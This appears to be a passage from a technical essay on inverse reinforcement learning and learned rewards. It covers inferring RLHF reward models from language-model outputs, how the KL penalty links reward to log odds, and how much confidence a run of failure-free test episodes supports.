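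None of this shows how to tune for a good reward, because matching the expert's states only tests imitation. AIRL's two versions showed that a method can imitate the expert better and still learn a worse reward. Tuning by state matching could therefore produce an excellent policy and a reward that is useless for anything else.

### Inferring what a language model was trained to maximise

Language models are an unusual test case because their developers often have the reward that shaped the behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second network learns a reward from the comparisons, and the language model trains on that reward. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats the trained model's outputs as expert demonstrations and uses a maximum margin method to look for the hidden reward. It reports that the extracted rewards align closely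 with human judgements.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. A reward that separates the model's answers from worse ones will therefore tend to agree with people, whether or not it resembles the reward used in training. If the training reward favoured long answers, for example, the extracted reward could agree with people on most comparisons and still miss that flaw, which an auditor would want to find. A better test would compare the extracted reward with the training reward on answers unlike those the model normally gives.

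In one idealised case, the mathematics of the two-door house shows how much we can learn about the reward from the model's probabilities. RLHF usually penalises the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. If β is the weight on this penalty and training reaches the exact optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. The difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt is therefore β times the change in their log odds. With β = 0.1, if training doubles the odds of one answer relative to another, its reward is about 0.07 higher. This calculation needs probabilities from both the starting model and the trained one, and it can't compare the rewards of answers to different prompts. A sample of outputs gives much less information, and real training may not reach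 the optimum.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) presents inverse reinforcement learning as a way to probe opaque reward models. It suggests that cognitive models of how people infer each other's goals could serve as another benchmark for learned rewards. Such a benchmark would be useful where no true reward exists, but it would be unreliable if the cognitive model described people poorly.

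### Twenty successes in twenty runs

Suppose an agent trained on a learned reward succeeds in all of 20 independent test runs. If it really fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)²⁰. This chance is 5% when p is 13.9%, so at 95% confidence the runs rule out only failure rates above about 14%. The same calculation gives:

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
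|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The limits in the table apply only if the runs can fail independently. In McKinney and colleagues' design, 50 new agents shared ten learned rewards. If all 50 had succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 5.8% if each agent could fail independently, but 26% if failures came from the reward, because there would then be only ten independent trials. Likewise, 50 test episodes with a single trained policy give no information about how often training fails.

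The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If landslides close route A on one day in 1,000, then 20 randomly chosen days include no landslide 98% of the time. An agent whose learned reward makes it choose the wrong road after every landslide would therefore almost certainly pass. If route A then closed permanently, the agent would fail every day, even though the calculation above was correct for the test conditions.

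A proof can cover conditions that no one has tested. Abbeel and Ng's inequality holds for every reward within its limits, which no number of test runs could establish. The theorem on potential shaping also shows why testing the bonus on door a in the original house is useless, since no policy there could reveal the error. It suggests a much better test, swapping the rooms.

However, a proof covers those cases only if its assumptions hold, and people often learn from experiments that they don't. AIRL's recovery theorem assumes that training has found the optimum. Retraining on AIRL's rewards tests the optimiser, the network and the code together, and it can reveal a failure before anyone knows which assumption was wrong. In Orsini and colleagues' study, human demonstrations violated an assumption of GAIL's theory.

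For neural-network rewards, I currently give the experiments more weight than the proofs, because the algorithms in the proofs differ so much from the code people run. The experiments would be more informative if researchers used the theorems to choose tests.
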